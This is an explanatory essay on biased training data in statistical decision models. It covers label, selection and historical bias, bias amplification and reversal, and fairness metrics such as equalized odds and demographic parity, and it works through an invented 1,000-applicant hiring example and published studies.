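# Biased Training Data: When to Correct It and When to Replicate Existing Practice

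## The question and the terms it depends on

Many organisations train statistical models on records of their own past decisions, such as decisions about loans, hiring or university admissions. They then use the models to score new cases or decide them. If the earlier decisions were unfair, or were made about an unusual set of applicants, the model may reproduce the unfairness or the skew. Some researchers and practitioners hold that an organisation must find and repair such faults before training a model. Others hold that a model built to work inside an existing operation is sometimes more useful if it reproduces that operation, faults included. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "bias" can refer to several different defects and occasionally to something that is not a defect.

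### How a model learns from records

The models discussed here learn from recorded cases, called *training data*. Each case has features (an applicant's degree, years of experience, test score) and a *label*, the answer attached to it, such as "hired" or "repaid". A learning algorithm starts with a poor rule for guessing the labels, compares its guesses with the actual labels, and adjusts the rule to reduce the errors. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes this as a search for a function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y) over the training data, where x is the features, y is the label, and J is the penalty for a wrong guess. The organisation then applies f to people who have no label yet.

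No step in this procedure checks the labels against the world. A rule counts as good if it matches the labels, even when they are wrong. The fact that a label is supposed to record, such as whether an applicant was actually qualified, is the *ground truth*. Labels rarely differ from the ground truth for photographs of cats, but they often do for judgements about people.

An employer may want to predict who will succeed in a job, but "success" is vague, and the employer observes it only in people it hired. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes the common workaround, which is to predict earlier evaluators' hiring decisions or ratings instead. These are *proxy labels*, recorded quantities that stand in for a ground truth nobody observed or could observe. Proxies need not be decisions; *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler,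 Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives arrest as a proxy for crime and medical spending as a proxy for medical need. A firm's own decisions are practical to use because, unlike most other proxies, they exist for every applicant, including those it rejected.

Another reason to learn from past decisions is that experienced managers often can't explain how they judge a case. A few decades ago, programmers tried to write experts' reasoning down as explicit rules, but these "expert systems" failed partly because the experts could not supply the rules. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes the approach that replaced them, in which people label examples and an algorithm learns to predict the labels. Software that grades essays by imitating teachers' past marks works this way. The chapter distinguishes such imitation from predicting an outcome, such as whether a borrower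 will repay, but adds that predicting an outcome often turns out to be imitation too, because someone had to decide what would count as the outcome.

An organisation can also have people, called *validators*, check, correct or supply the labels before training. A validator may work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for judging a case. In university admissions, a rubric might cover coursework, grades, work experience and letters of reference.

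### The two positions

*Correction* means changing the data, the label, the features or the training so that the model does not reproduce a bias in the records. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that "in some ways models are just a mirror of the data", and that developers therefore have to intervene on the data. Supporters of correction also worry that prejudice is harder to recognise once a model has learned it. The model turns a manager's prejudice into a score, which people may examine less critically than they would a colleague's opinion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that bias in historical data may pass into a model along with "a false claim of fairness". On this view, a firm's past practice does not justify building a model that continues it.

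*Replication* means training a model to reproduce the records of an existing operation as they stand. Its supporters argue that a model has to fit the customers, staff and habits of the operation it serves, and that one trained on corrected records may not. *Managing Bias in Human-Annotated Data* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2021) argues that removing bias can itself do harm. If someone searches for pictures of nurses and the engine evens out the sexes without saying so, that person may come away believing that men and women are equally common in nursing. The paper cites the computer scientist Jeffrey Ullman, who holds that there is nothing wrong with data that show the world accurately, even if people wish the world were different. Replication can also improve consistency, because a model trained on many graders' marks smooths out some of the variation between graders. The paper still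 recommends that developers identify bias, measure it, show it to users and let them adjust for it, and it names job applications as a setting where users may need an adjustment for fairness.

### Four defects under one name

In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,520 articles by topic and found that researchers use "bias" in different and sometimes incompatible senses. Some mean a social harm, while others mean a neutral, adjustable statistical parameter. The dispute over past decisions depends mostly on four narrower terms.

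*Label bias* is a systematic gap between label and ground truth that differs between groups. It does not include random errors that affect everyone alike. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) gives the example of a résumé-scoring system trained on the past scores of a hiring manager who marks one group down, so that some good résumés have bad scores. In the paper's model, some true positives in the disfavoured group become negatives, but no negatives become positives. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) also allows for members of a favoured group getting positive labels they did not earn. Proxies can introduce label bias in more than one way at once. If a firm uses promotions to measure skill, the labels can be biased both because promotion is different from skill and because managers decided the promotions, as *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out.

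Features can be similarly biased even when the labels are accurate. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of measuring job stability by "days worked in the past three years", which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave.

*Selection bias* is a systematic difference between the cases in the data and the cases the model will meet. Favier and his co-authors find a likely instance in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens. If Dutch citizens were more willing to report foreigners than each other, the data over-represented fraud by foreigners and under-represented fraud by Dutch nationals, even if every entry was true.

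The difference between these two defects matters in practice, as Suresh and Guttag show with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. Her data has too few pictures of women, so the detector improves when she collects more. The other has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more women's files, but nothing changes, because the ratings in the new files come from the same source as the old ones and record the wrong thing.

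*Selective labels* are outcomes known only for the people a past decision-maker chose. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, recounts meeting the problem while consulting for a small-loans company. The company knew whether an applicant repaid only if its loan officers had approved the loan. When the officers had refused someone a model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. This made it easy to test a model that was stricter than the officers but hard to test one that was more generous. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates two kinds of missing outcome. Some exist but have not been observed, such as a disease in a patient whom no doctor tested, while others never came into being, such as the job performance of a person a firm did not hire.

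This is a serious obstacle to checking a model as well as training one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants misstates the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. The direction of the resulting bias is also hard to predict. According to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), a model trained on cases selected by biased decision-makers can reverse the discrimination for certain prediction tasks when the labels are accurate.

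*Historical bias* is real inequality in the world that accurate data reflect. In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should return the same share of women. Such results would be accurate, so better sampling or more careful measurement would not change them. People, including those affected, must judge whether the results are acceptable, and they may reject them despite their accuracy.

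A gap between groups in lending records can come from label bias or from historical bias, and the data will look much the same either way. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) separates the two in an example about a bank. In the version with biased labels, the recorded repayment rates favour men, who face easier conditions, so the rates don't accurately reflect applicants' creditworthiness. As the distortion grows, a model trained on those rates gets steadily worse at predicting the true label.

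### What "our operations are biased" can mean

A *biased operation* is an existing process, such as hiring or lending, whose decisions or clientele are systematically skewed between groups. A manager who admits to running one could be describing any of three situations, and the debate over whether to correct or replicate existing practice is different in each.

Data may be skewed because most of a service's users belong to one group. Demartini and his co-authors imagine a recommendation service with 90% of its users in group A and 10% in group B, and very different tastes in the two groups. This skew involves no unfair treatment and need not involve false labels. If the service recommends films, cannot tell the groups apart and offers equal numbers of A-films and B-films, most users will get many films they dislike. Replicating the skew seems sensible while the audience stays the same, but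 less so once the service wants to attract more B users, about whom it has little data. The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux writes that "the notion of bias depends on the intended use", and gives a medical example where the stakes are higher. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, work poorly on dark skin because the clinical studies included too few dark-skinned people. Replication can also serve a minority poorly when the audience never changes. Suresh and Guttag note that when a group is only 5% of the population, even a perfectly representative sample will still tend to give a less reliable model for that group. The dispute in this case is therefore about whom the model will serve and how poorly it may be allowed to serve a minority.

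Or the decision-makers may be unfair. In the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants used a computer program to sort them, based on its admission files from earlier years. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts that the people who had made those earlier selections were biased against women and people with an immigrant background. Many of the old labels were wrong if they were meant to show who deserved a place, though all of them were correct as records of what the selectors did. A defender of replication therefore needs a purpose that the selectors' actual choices serve better than sound choices would. Forecasting how many offers the same selectors will make next year is such a purpose, but choosing future doctors is much harder to defend as one.

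The remaining possibility is that outcomes are unequal because society is. Suppose a lender's officers are scrupulous and its applicants are typical of the country, but one group repays less often because its members earn less and have smaller savings. The lender's records are accurate, so correction means training a model to depart from them for the sake of a goal, and someone has to choose that goal and answer for it. A model that replicates the records would be more accurate, which is a real advantage to a lender that needs its money back. Critics can accept that the records are accurate and still object that the model will help keep the poorer group poor. More data would not settle this disagreement, which is about what the lender owes to people whose disadvantage it did not cause.

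Real operations mix these situations. A lower acceptance rate for one group can occur in any of them, so a firm cannot determine from the rate alone which argument applies.

### An invented firm with 1,000 applicants

An artificial example can hold two of the three situations fixed. Suppose a firm has received 1,000 applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and 200 applicants in each group are qualified. The *base rate* of qualification, the share of a group for which the ground truth is positive, is therefore equal in the two groups. (The base rate of a label is the share of a group with a positive label.) Each file shows the applicant's group and whether the applicant is qualified, though real files seldom show this so plainly.

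The clientele is balanced and the groups are equally qualified, but the managers treated them differently. They accepted all 200 qualified applicants from group A, only 80 of the 200 qualified applicants from group B, and nobody else.

| | Applicants | Qualified | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Group B | 500 | 200 | 80 |

The acceptance rate is 40% for group A and 16% for group B.

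## How bias in past decisions reaches a trained model

Supporters of correction expect a model trained on prejudiced decisions to apply the same prejudice to all later applicants. The invented firm with 1,000 applicants is a good first test of this because its files are so simple.

### From 16% to zero

An algorithm can sort these files into four piles, by group and by qualification. The decisions in three piles are easy to predict because the managers treated everyone in each pile alike. The fourth holds the 200 qualified applicants from group B, of whom the managers accepted 80 and rejected 120. Nothing in the files distinguishes the 80 from the 120. If the model has to answer yes or no and all errors count equally, it rejects all 200, because that produces 80 errors and accepting them all would produce 120. Group B's acceptance rate therefore falls from 16% under the managers to zero under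 the model.

The algorithm scores a model by how often it agrees with the managers. This model agrees with them in 920 of the 1,000 files, whereas a fair rule that accepted every qualified person would agree in only 880, so training favors the model over the fair rule. Measured against who was actually qualified, however, the fair rule makes no mistakes, the managers made 120, and the model makes 200. A firm that checked the model only against its own records would see 92% accuracy and might well be satisfied with it.

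Researchers call this *bias amplification*. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English language learners' work, measures it as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the training data. The firm's records have a gap of 24 percentage points (40% against 16%) and the model's predictions have a gap of 40 points, so the amplification is 16 points.

The extra 16 points come from the last step, when the model turns a probability into a decision. Most models first produce a score, which for a qualified applicant from group B would be 40%, the rate at which the managers accepted such applicants. Rounding that score down to "no" rejects them all. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, studied this rounding for models whose probabilities are right on average. They proved that if the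 features carry no information about the label, picking the likelier label gives everyone the most common one. If the features completely determine the label, rounding causes no distortion. In between, the distortion can be no larger than the model's average error. The first result applies to the qualified applicants from group B, because nothing in their files indicates which of them the managers accepted.

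The effect can be large. An American company that sells voter data estimates how likely each voter is to be of each race, then records the likeliest one. In North Carolina, its file listed 28.2% fewer African-American voters than had described themselves that way when registering. Dong and colleagues trace 16.3 points of the shortfall to faulty probabilities and the other 11.9 to this rounding. Drawing each label at random, in proportion to the probabilities, removes the shortfall due to rounding, but in their data it cut the share of voters labelled correctly from 84.4% to 77.6%.

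This also matters to supporters of replication, because a firm that trains a model on its managers' decisions in the ordinary way will not necessarily get a model that behaves as they did. The invented firm could accept each qualified applicant from group B with a probability of 40%, which would restore the managers' 16% on average. It could also rank applicants by score and fill 280 places from the top, taking 200 people from group A and then 80 from group B. With only 200 places, the same ranking would again leave group B with none.

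How much a model amplifies bias depends on how well the features separate the labels. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when they separate them poorly, even the best possible classifier can predict one label nearly always, although that label is only slightly more common. In controlled experiments with images, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found amplification mainly where the group was easier to recognise than what the model was supposed to predict. *Bias In, Bias Out?*, a 2026 paper on image recognition (not the economics paper of the same name), shows how heavily a model can rely on an easy feature. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained an ordinary network to read digits on coloured backgrounds. When the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, the network read 88.9% of digits correctly on a test where colour was unrelated to the digit.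 When the match rose to 99.7%, accuracy fell to 66.1%. Job applications plausibly pose the same problem, since it is usually easier to tell from a file whether someone is a woman than whether she will be good at the job.

In the invented firm, deleting group membership from the files removes the bias from the model's decisions, but only because nothing else in the files reveals an applicant's group. The training data then contain 400 qualified applicants, of whom the managers accepted 280. "Accept" is therefore the more likely label, and the model accepts all 400.

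### An experiment with a known amount of bias

Real applications contain names, pronouns, hobbies, schools and referees' phrasing. To measure how much bias passes through this material, a researcher would want to know each applicant's true merit and the exact size of the prejudice, but real records contain neither. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Calvin Isley, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel therefore took real applications and added the prejudice themselves.

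The researchers used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Admissions officers had scored each one on a scale from 4 to 20, with most applicants between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the ground truth. They then made biased labels by raising each man's score by a random amount averaging *b* points and lowering each woman's score by a random amount with the same average. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5. At 2.5, a man and a woman of equal merit ended up 5 points apart on average, a very large gap on this scale.

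To train a model on essays and letters, the researchers turned the text into *embeddings*, long lists of numbers with which a language model summarises a text. About 1,000 numbers described each applicant's résumé, essays, letters of recommendation and transcripts. The researchers did not include gender as a separate input, because a real university probably could not lawfully use it.

Their measure of bias comes from field experiments in which researchers send employers matching résumés under different names. A language model produced a male and a female version of each application, changing the name, pronouns, titles, family words such as "daughter", and memberships such as sororities. The bias of a prediction model is the average difference between the scores it predicts for the male and the female version of the same application. For the injected prejudice, the researchers derived this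 formula:

bias(ν) = bias(μ) + 2*b* × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))]

Here X is an application, and T(X, m) and T(X, f) are its male and female versions. ν is the best possible prediction of the biased score from the embedding, and μ is the best possible prediction of the original score. π is the probability that the applicant is a man, given only the embedding. E is the average over all applicants. The factor 2*b* is the injected gap, since men gain *b* points and women lose *b*.

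The formula holds because the best estimate of a biased score is the best estimate of the true score plus the best estimate of the bias. The injected bias depends only on gender, so a model estimates it by estimating gender. A model whose inputs carry no information about gender would add the same amount to every score, which would leave the ranking of applicants unchanged. If the inputs reveal gender with certainty, the model would add the full *b* for every man and subtract it for every woman.

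So the average at the end of the formula works as a pass-through rate. It is 0 if changing the names and pronouns makes no difference to how male the embedding looks, and 1 if it takes the embedding from certainly female to certainly male. Isley and colleagues estimated it at 0.91, so their models inherited about 91% of the gap they put into the labels. At *b* = 2.5, including a baseline bias of −0.64 from another source, the formula predicts that the male version of an application will score about 3.9 points higher. The bias they measured in the trained models broadly followed the formula.

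In a separate test, the researchers trained models to predict gender from the embeddings and obtained an AUC of 99.6%. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 50%. They then *redacted* the applications, replacing names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they". The AUC was still 81.3%, because the models could often predict gender from subtle regularities in the remaining text.

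This makes redaction less protective than it looks. A model that is given only redacted text will always pass the name-swapping test, because the male and female versions of an application become identical. It can still mark down real women, because their redacted files differ from men's in many small ways that swapping names doesn't change. An auditor who relied on that test would miss the bias.

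To see how the inherited bias affects admissions, the researchers admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. As *b* rose, the share of women in the class dropped steeply, reaching effectively zero at 2.5. The class also got worse by the officers' original scores because the model replaced stronger women with weaker men, which would give even a university with no interest in fairness a reason to object.

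This result comes from one programme and one invented prejudice, and the formula assumes that the bias depends only on gender. A real selector might be harsher on mothers than on other women, or harsher on women who apply from engineering, which would complicate the calculation. The 91% figure also comes from a single embedding model. With an open-source alternative, the pass-through rate was 67%, although gender was almost as easy to predict. The general pattern held up better than the exact number. It appeared again when the researchers gave the advantage to white applicants, and when they replaced the officers' scores with students' first-year grades in quantitative courses. The test with grades matters because the officers' scores could themselves be biased, an objection that is harder to make about marks in statistics.

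*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models can learn age prejudice from employers' real decisions, without researchers adding it to the data. The decisions came from an earlier experiment in which economists sent 40,208 made-up résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities, randomly assigning ages to applicants with comparable skills and experience. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Among applicants whom employers had not called back, one of the models trained to copy these decisions picked the younger ones 3.8 percentage points more often. It learned this preference even though it predicted callbacks poorly overall, with an AUC of about 58%.

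The same study shows the problem with also using biased labels to test a model. Sariola and colleagues balanced the training data so that both age groups had equal callback rates. When tested against the employers' decisions, the new model seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 points. The researchers then estimated which callbacks had depended on age, changed those labels in the test data, and tested the model again. This time it favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points. The changed labels are only estimates, so the exact size of the lean is uncertain, but a firm that tested the model against its own records would have got the direction wrong.

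All these models learned from the decisions themselves, but a general-purpose language model that a firm asks to choose between candidates was not trained on the firm's records. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 language models invented candidates for 177 occupations and compared the choices with past field experiments on employers. Human employers responded positively to Black candidates 32% less often than to equally qualified white ones, while the models that developers had tuned to follow instructions preferred Black candidates by 9%. Disabled candidates got 41% fewer positive responses from employers and 6% fewer from the tuned models. The tuned models preferred women by 13%, compared with 4% for employers.

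Much of this came from the later stage of training, in which developers adapt a model to human norms and preferences. Across ten pairs of models from before and after that stage, the additional training multiplied the advantages of women and Black candidates roughly fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability. The small effects in the earlier models are weak evidence that they were fair, since they hardly responded to qualifications either. But the study is evidence against the idea that a model trained on human writing simply reproduces the prejudices of human employers.

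### Skewed predictions from sound labels

In the admissions experiment, a model trained on the officers' original scores, with no prejudice added, rated the male version of an application 0.64 points below the female version. This baseline bias of −0.64 is a rough estimate, with a margin of 0.56. The most obvious explanation would be that the officers favoured women.

Isley and colleagues found little sign of that. With the officers' help, they had drawn up a rubric of 396 features that matter in judging an application. Among men and women with similar rubric results, men scored 0.17 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The skew seems to have come from the embeddings.

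Their explanation is that the embeddings leave out something the officers valued and that women had more of. Suppose that the officers reward public service, that women in the pool have done more of it, and that the embeddings capture it badly. A model trained to predict the officers' scores will then award points for female gender cues, because files with those cues tend to score higher. Changing the name and pronouns on a file will change the prediction, even though the applicant's merits are the same. For a simple linear model, the researchers write this bias as how far the features shift when the gender cues change, multiplied by how much weight the model puts on those features. The bias can arise even if every label is correct. They suggest that missing features might also explain the fault in Amazon's well-known hiring tool, which most people attribute to biased hiring records.

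A skewed model is therefore not proof of skewed records. If important features are missing, the firm should collect fuller files, but doing so may make things worse if the labels are biased, because it gives the model more ways to recognise the group. A firm that responded to the −0.64 by correcting its officers' scores would probably have damaged good data.

### How prejudice can favour its victims

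In the cases so far, the model has either reproduced the prejudice in the records or amplified it. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that this prejudice can also push the model in the opposite direction, which they call *bias reversal*. Their main example is police searches for contraband, illustrated below with invented numbers.

Suppose officers stop 300 white and 300 Black pedestrians whose records show the same age, build, place and time of day. In each group, 100 people seem calm, 100 seem uneasy and 100 have a suspicious bulge under their coat. Contraband is found on 5 of those who seem calm, 20 of those who seem uneasy and 50 of those with a bulge, so 75 of the 300 people in each group, or 25%, are carrying it. The officers can see these signs but do not record them.

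The officers search only the 100 white pedestrians with a bulge, and they find contraband on 50. Because they are prejudiced against Black pedestrians, they search the uneasy ones as well as those with a bulge, and they find contraband on 70 of the 200 they search. An analyst trains a model on the searches to predict who is carrying contraband. The model has no data on bulges or unease. Searches of white people succeeded 50% of the time and searches of Black people 35% of the time, so the model rates white pedestrians as more likely to carry contraband. If the officers had been so prejudiced that they searched every Black pedestrian, the model would have correctly estimated the risk for Black pedestrians at 25%, but its estimate for white pedestrians would still have been 50%.

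Officers who are prejudiced against a group search its members on weaker suspicion, so more innocent people enter the data and the group's record looks more innocent. Rambachan and Roth assume that an officer searches a pedestrian if E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ *c* − τR. The left side is the officer's estimate of the chance that the person is carrying contraband (Y), given the recorded features X, the unrecorded features U, and race R, which is 1 for a Black pedestrian and 0 for a white one. On the right side, *c* is the cost of a search and τ is the strength of the prejudice. They prove that as τ rises, the trained model's predicted risk falls or stays the same for Black pedestrians and does not change for white pedestrians.

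The proof depends on several conditions. Outcomes must be known only for the people the officers searched, and the analyst must train on those people without adjusting for how they were selected. The prejudice must take the form of a lower threshold for searching one group, as if the officers gained something extra from searching its members. Stereotypes that distort an officer's estimate of risk might have a different effect. The officers must also know something useful that the records omit. If they acted only on recorded details, they would treat everyone with the same details alike, and a lower threshold would not change the success rate among those people.

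The outcome must also be recorded honestly. An officer who plants evidence on Black pedestrians, or overlooks evidence on white ones, puts the prejudice back into the label. In employment this condition is doubtful, because performance is usually recorded as a supervisor's rating, and the supervisor may share the prejudices of whoever did the hiring.

Other conditions are less strict. The result still holds if officers make random errors in judging risk, within limits. The basic proof includes race as an input to the model, but the result also holds without it if the other features reveal race completely. If they reveal it only partly, the effect can be in either direction. The theorem also concerns ideal predictions from unlimited data, while every police force has limited data.

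The same argument applies to hiring, where prejudice produces fewer records for the disfavoured group instead of more. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires only those who impress in ways their files do not show, such as in an interview. These people then do well, so a model trained on the performance of past employees predicts high performance for Black applicants. The more prejudiced the manager, the more the model overestimates them. The reverse should happen at a firm that has favoured a group. The firm hires people with weaker unrecorded qualities, which lowers the group's average performance in the data, so a model will underestimate applicants from that group.

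The invented firm shows that these conditions can't be taken for granted. Its managers hired only qualified people, 200 from group A and 80 from group B. If all 280 then did well, the firm's performance records would contain no failures from either group. The reversal would not occur, and a model could not learn from those records to tell good applicants from bad ones.

Rambachan and Roth checked their result with data from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, covering more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded information and hid it from the final model. They then simulated officers with different degrees of prejudice by deleting some of the searches. As the simulated prejudice against African Americans grew, the model placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population. This shows that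 the effect can appear in a finite amount of realistic data. It doesn't show that real officers behave as the theory assumes, because the researchers made the simulated officers behave that way.

The "bias reversal" theorem is also narrower than its name suggests, because it compares more prejudiced officers with less prejudiced ones and leaves open whether the resulting model is fair. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, used data from the same New York programme to train a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon. They adjusted the model so that, among people the police had stopped, it wrongly targeted 11% of the innocent members of every racial group. When they reweighted the data to resemble the city's population, they found that the model would still wrongly target 11% of innocent white non-Hispanic people, but 14%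 to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

The adjustment failed because the innocent people in police records are not typical of innocent people in general. If the police stop one group on weak evidence, the innocent people in that group's records will tend to look harmless, and a threshold that spares most of them will be too harsh for the group as a whole. Kallus and Zhou assume that selection into the data depends on recorded details, so the hidden information that causes bias reversal does not affect their result. They also ask a different question, which is whether a model adjusted for fairness on skewed data is fair to the wider population. Both results could be true of the same city. A prejudiced police force might produce a model that treats Black pedestrians less harshly than a less prejudiced force's model would, but still worse than white pedestrians.

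### The choice of label

Reversal disappears if the analyst changes what the model predicts. One option is to predict whether officers would *search* a person. This label exists for everyone the officers stopped, and more prejudice leads to more searches of Black pedestrians and so to a higher prediction for them. Another option is to predict whether officers searched a person *and* found contraband, counting everyone they did not search as innocent. This also restores inheritance, because the police find more contraband in whichever group they search more. The table applies the three labels to the 300 Black pedestrians in the example, 25% of whom carry contraband whatever the officers do.

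| Whom the officers search | Label: contraband found, searched people only | Label: searched or not | Label: contraband found, unsearched people counted as innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a bulge (no prejudice) | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Uneasy people as well | 35% | 67% | 23% |
| Everyone | 25% | 100% | 25% |

As prejudice increases down the columns, the prediction falls under the first label and rises under the other two. The people, the officers and the searches are the same throughout. With the first label, prejudice affects who gets into the data but each label is true, while the other two include everyone but have labels that reflect the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth prove that this holds generally in their model, and their New York simulation gave the same pattern.

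Medical records commonly count missing outcomes as negative, so an untested patient appears healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, warn that models trained on such records can amplify the bias if doctors test some groups less than others. Unlike heavy searching, which makes a group look more criminal, light testing makes a group look healthier than it is, and its members may then miss treatment they need.

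A model therefore learns whatever bias the records contain under one common way of training, but not in general. Developers need to know which column of the records a model will learn from before they can predict how managers' prejudice will affect it. In hiring, they commonly choose the managers' decision, which carries the managers' prejudice straight into the model. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) examines which choice of column would earn the firm more.

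## What counts as an error in the data

To correct its records, a firm needs a standard to compare them with. The invented firm has one because each file shows whether the applicant is qualified. Real firms have test scores, references and their managers' decisions, and must assume how these relate to the qualities they care about. Which entries count as errors depends on that assumption.

### Two assumptions about the same records

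The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, which they call the *construct space*, from the features a decision-maker can observe, which they call the *observed space*. An employer hiring salespeople wants to know how well each candidate would sell, but sees only a CV, a cover letter and an interview. A university that values perseverance may have to rely on a questionnaire in which applicants rate their own.

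Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so whoever designs a model has to assume how faithfully the observations reflect it. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) sets out the two assumptions that Friedler and her co-authors describe. Under "what you see is what you get", the observed features are a good stand-in for the real qualities, so a gap between groups in the records reflects a real gap. Under "we're all equal", the groups are essentially alike in the qualities that matter, so a gap in the records must come from how someone measured or judged their members.

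Suppose the invented firm loses the column showing who was qualified and keeps only its managers' decisions, which accepted 40% of group A and 16% of group B. An analyst who trusts the records will conclude that 80 people in group B were suitable, and that accepting 200 to match group A's rate would mean hiring 120 unsuitable people. An analyst who assumes that the groups are equally qualified will conclude that the managers treated them differently and that a model trained on the decisions will do the same. But this analyst still doesn't know the right acceptance rate, because they can't tell from the decisions alone whether the managers overlooked 120 good people in group B, as they in fact did, or were too generous to group A.

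The assumptions also matter for comparing individuals. Suppose an applicant from group A and an applicant from group B both score 70 on an aptitude test. If the test measures both groups equally well, the two deserve the same decision. If it understates everyone in group B by 10 points, the applicant from group B is stronger, and treating the two alike is unfair to that person. To apply the principle of treating similar people alike, someone must first decide whether "similar" refers to test scores or actual aptitude.

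The truth may also lie between the two assumptions. If 150 people in group B were qualified, a firm that trusted its records and accepted the same 80 would miss 70 of them. A firm that assumed equality and accepted 200 would accept at least 50 who were not qualified. Friedler and her co-authors allow for such cases and claim that equal acceptance rates are sure to undo a distortion only if the groups really are equal.

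Evidence from outside the records can make one assumption more believable. Hertweck and colleagues, for example, mention research that questions whether standardised tests measure verbal ability equally well across racial groups. A firm that has no such evidence and uses its data unchanged is relying on the first assumption, though it may feel that it is being neutral.

### A test for fairness metrics

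A *fairness metric* is a condition that a model's decisions must meet to count as fair between groups. Researchers have proposed dozens, and many treat the labels in the data as correct. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) proposes a simple way to identify these metrics. It uses a perfect classifier, meaning a model that reproduces every label in its data, along with any bias the labels contain. A metric is *bias-preserving* if a perfect classifier always satisfies it, and *bias-transforming* if a perfect classifier can fail it.

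In the invented firm, a perfect classifier would accept exactly the 280 people the managers accepted. (No real model could do this, because nothing in the files separates the 80 from the 120 in group B.)

*Equalized odds*, a common bias-preserving metric, requires a model to have the same error rates in each group, measured against the labels. The model must accept the same share of each group among people labelled "accepted", and likewise among people labelled "rejected". The perfect classifier passes because it accepts everyone labelled "accepted" and no one labelled "rejected" in both groups. The 120 qualified people it turns down don't count as errors, because they are labelled "rejected".

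*Demographic parity* is bias-transforming. It requires the model to accept the same share of each group, whatever the labels. The perfect classifier fails this requirement because it accepts 40% of group A and 16% of group B.

The two metrics also give different results for a rule that accepts all 400 qualified applicants. The rule satisfies demographic parity because it accepts 40% of each group. But the firm's files label 420 members of group B "rejected", and the rule accepts 120 of them, or 29%, compared with 0% of those labelled "rejected" in group A. An auditor who applied equalized odds to these files would report that the rule was biased in favour of group B.

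Equalized odds can still be useful here, because it detects the bias of the model that rejected everyone in group B. That model accepted all 200 people labelled "accepted" in group A and none of the 80 in group B. Wachter and her co-authors see the purpose of bias-preserving metrics as stopping a model from adding new bias to what the data already contain. If the labels had recorded who was qualified, the same metric would also have flagged the managers' decisions, since they accepted 100% of the qualified people in group A and 40% in group B.

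Wachter and colleagues applied their test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and classed 13 as bias-preserving, although two of these qualify only if a model can copy the labels perfectly without using the protected attribute, such as race or sex. Well-known theorems show that a model generally cannot satisfy several popular metrics at once, but they exclude perfect classifiers, which satisfy all the bias-preserving metrics together. Choosing among those metrics therefore settles only how a model should spread its errors, and someone still has to answer the moral question of whether the labels are acceptable.

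For decisions about people, Wachter and her co-authors recommend bias-transforming metrics, mainly because of the aims of EU non-discrimination law. They admit that these metrics can also go wrong. The invented firm could satisfy demographic parity by accepting the 200 qualified people from group A and choosing 200 from group B by lottery, but only about 80 of the latter would be qualified, no more than the managers found. Lending is a more serious case, because if one group earns less due to past discrimination, a lender that equalises approval rates may give loans to people who cannot repay them, and their bankruptcies would leave the group worse off.

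A lender could instead require equal approval rates only among applicants with similar salaries. This version, *conditional demographic parity*, avoids some of the bad loans, but someone has to choose which factors to hold constant, and a firm might choose whichever ones make its own gap in approval rates disappear. Wachter and her co-authors reply that if the firm publishes its choice, regulators and the people affected can at least dispute it.

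### Scoring a model against the records it should correct

The same problem affects accuracy, the most common measure of a model's quality. The table shows the results for the 1,000 applicants, scored first against the managers' decisions and then against who was qualified.

| | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Agreement with the records | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The managers | 200 | 80 | 100% | 88% |
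| The replicating model | 200 | 0 | 92% | 80% |
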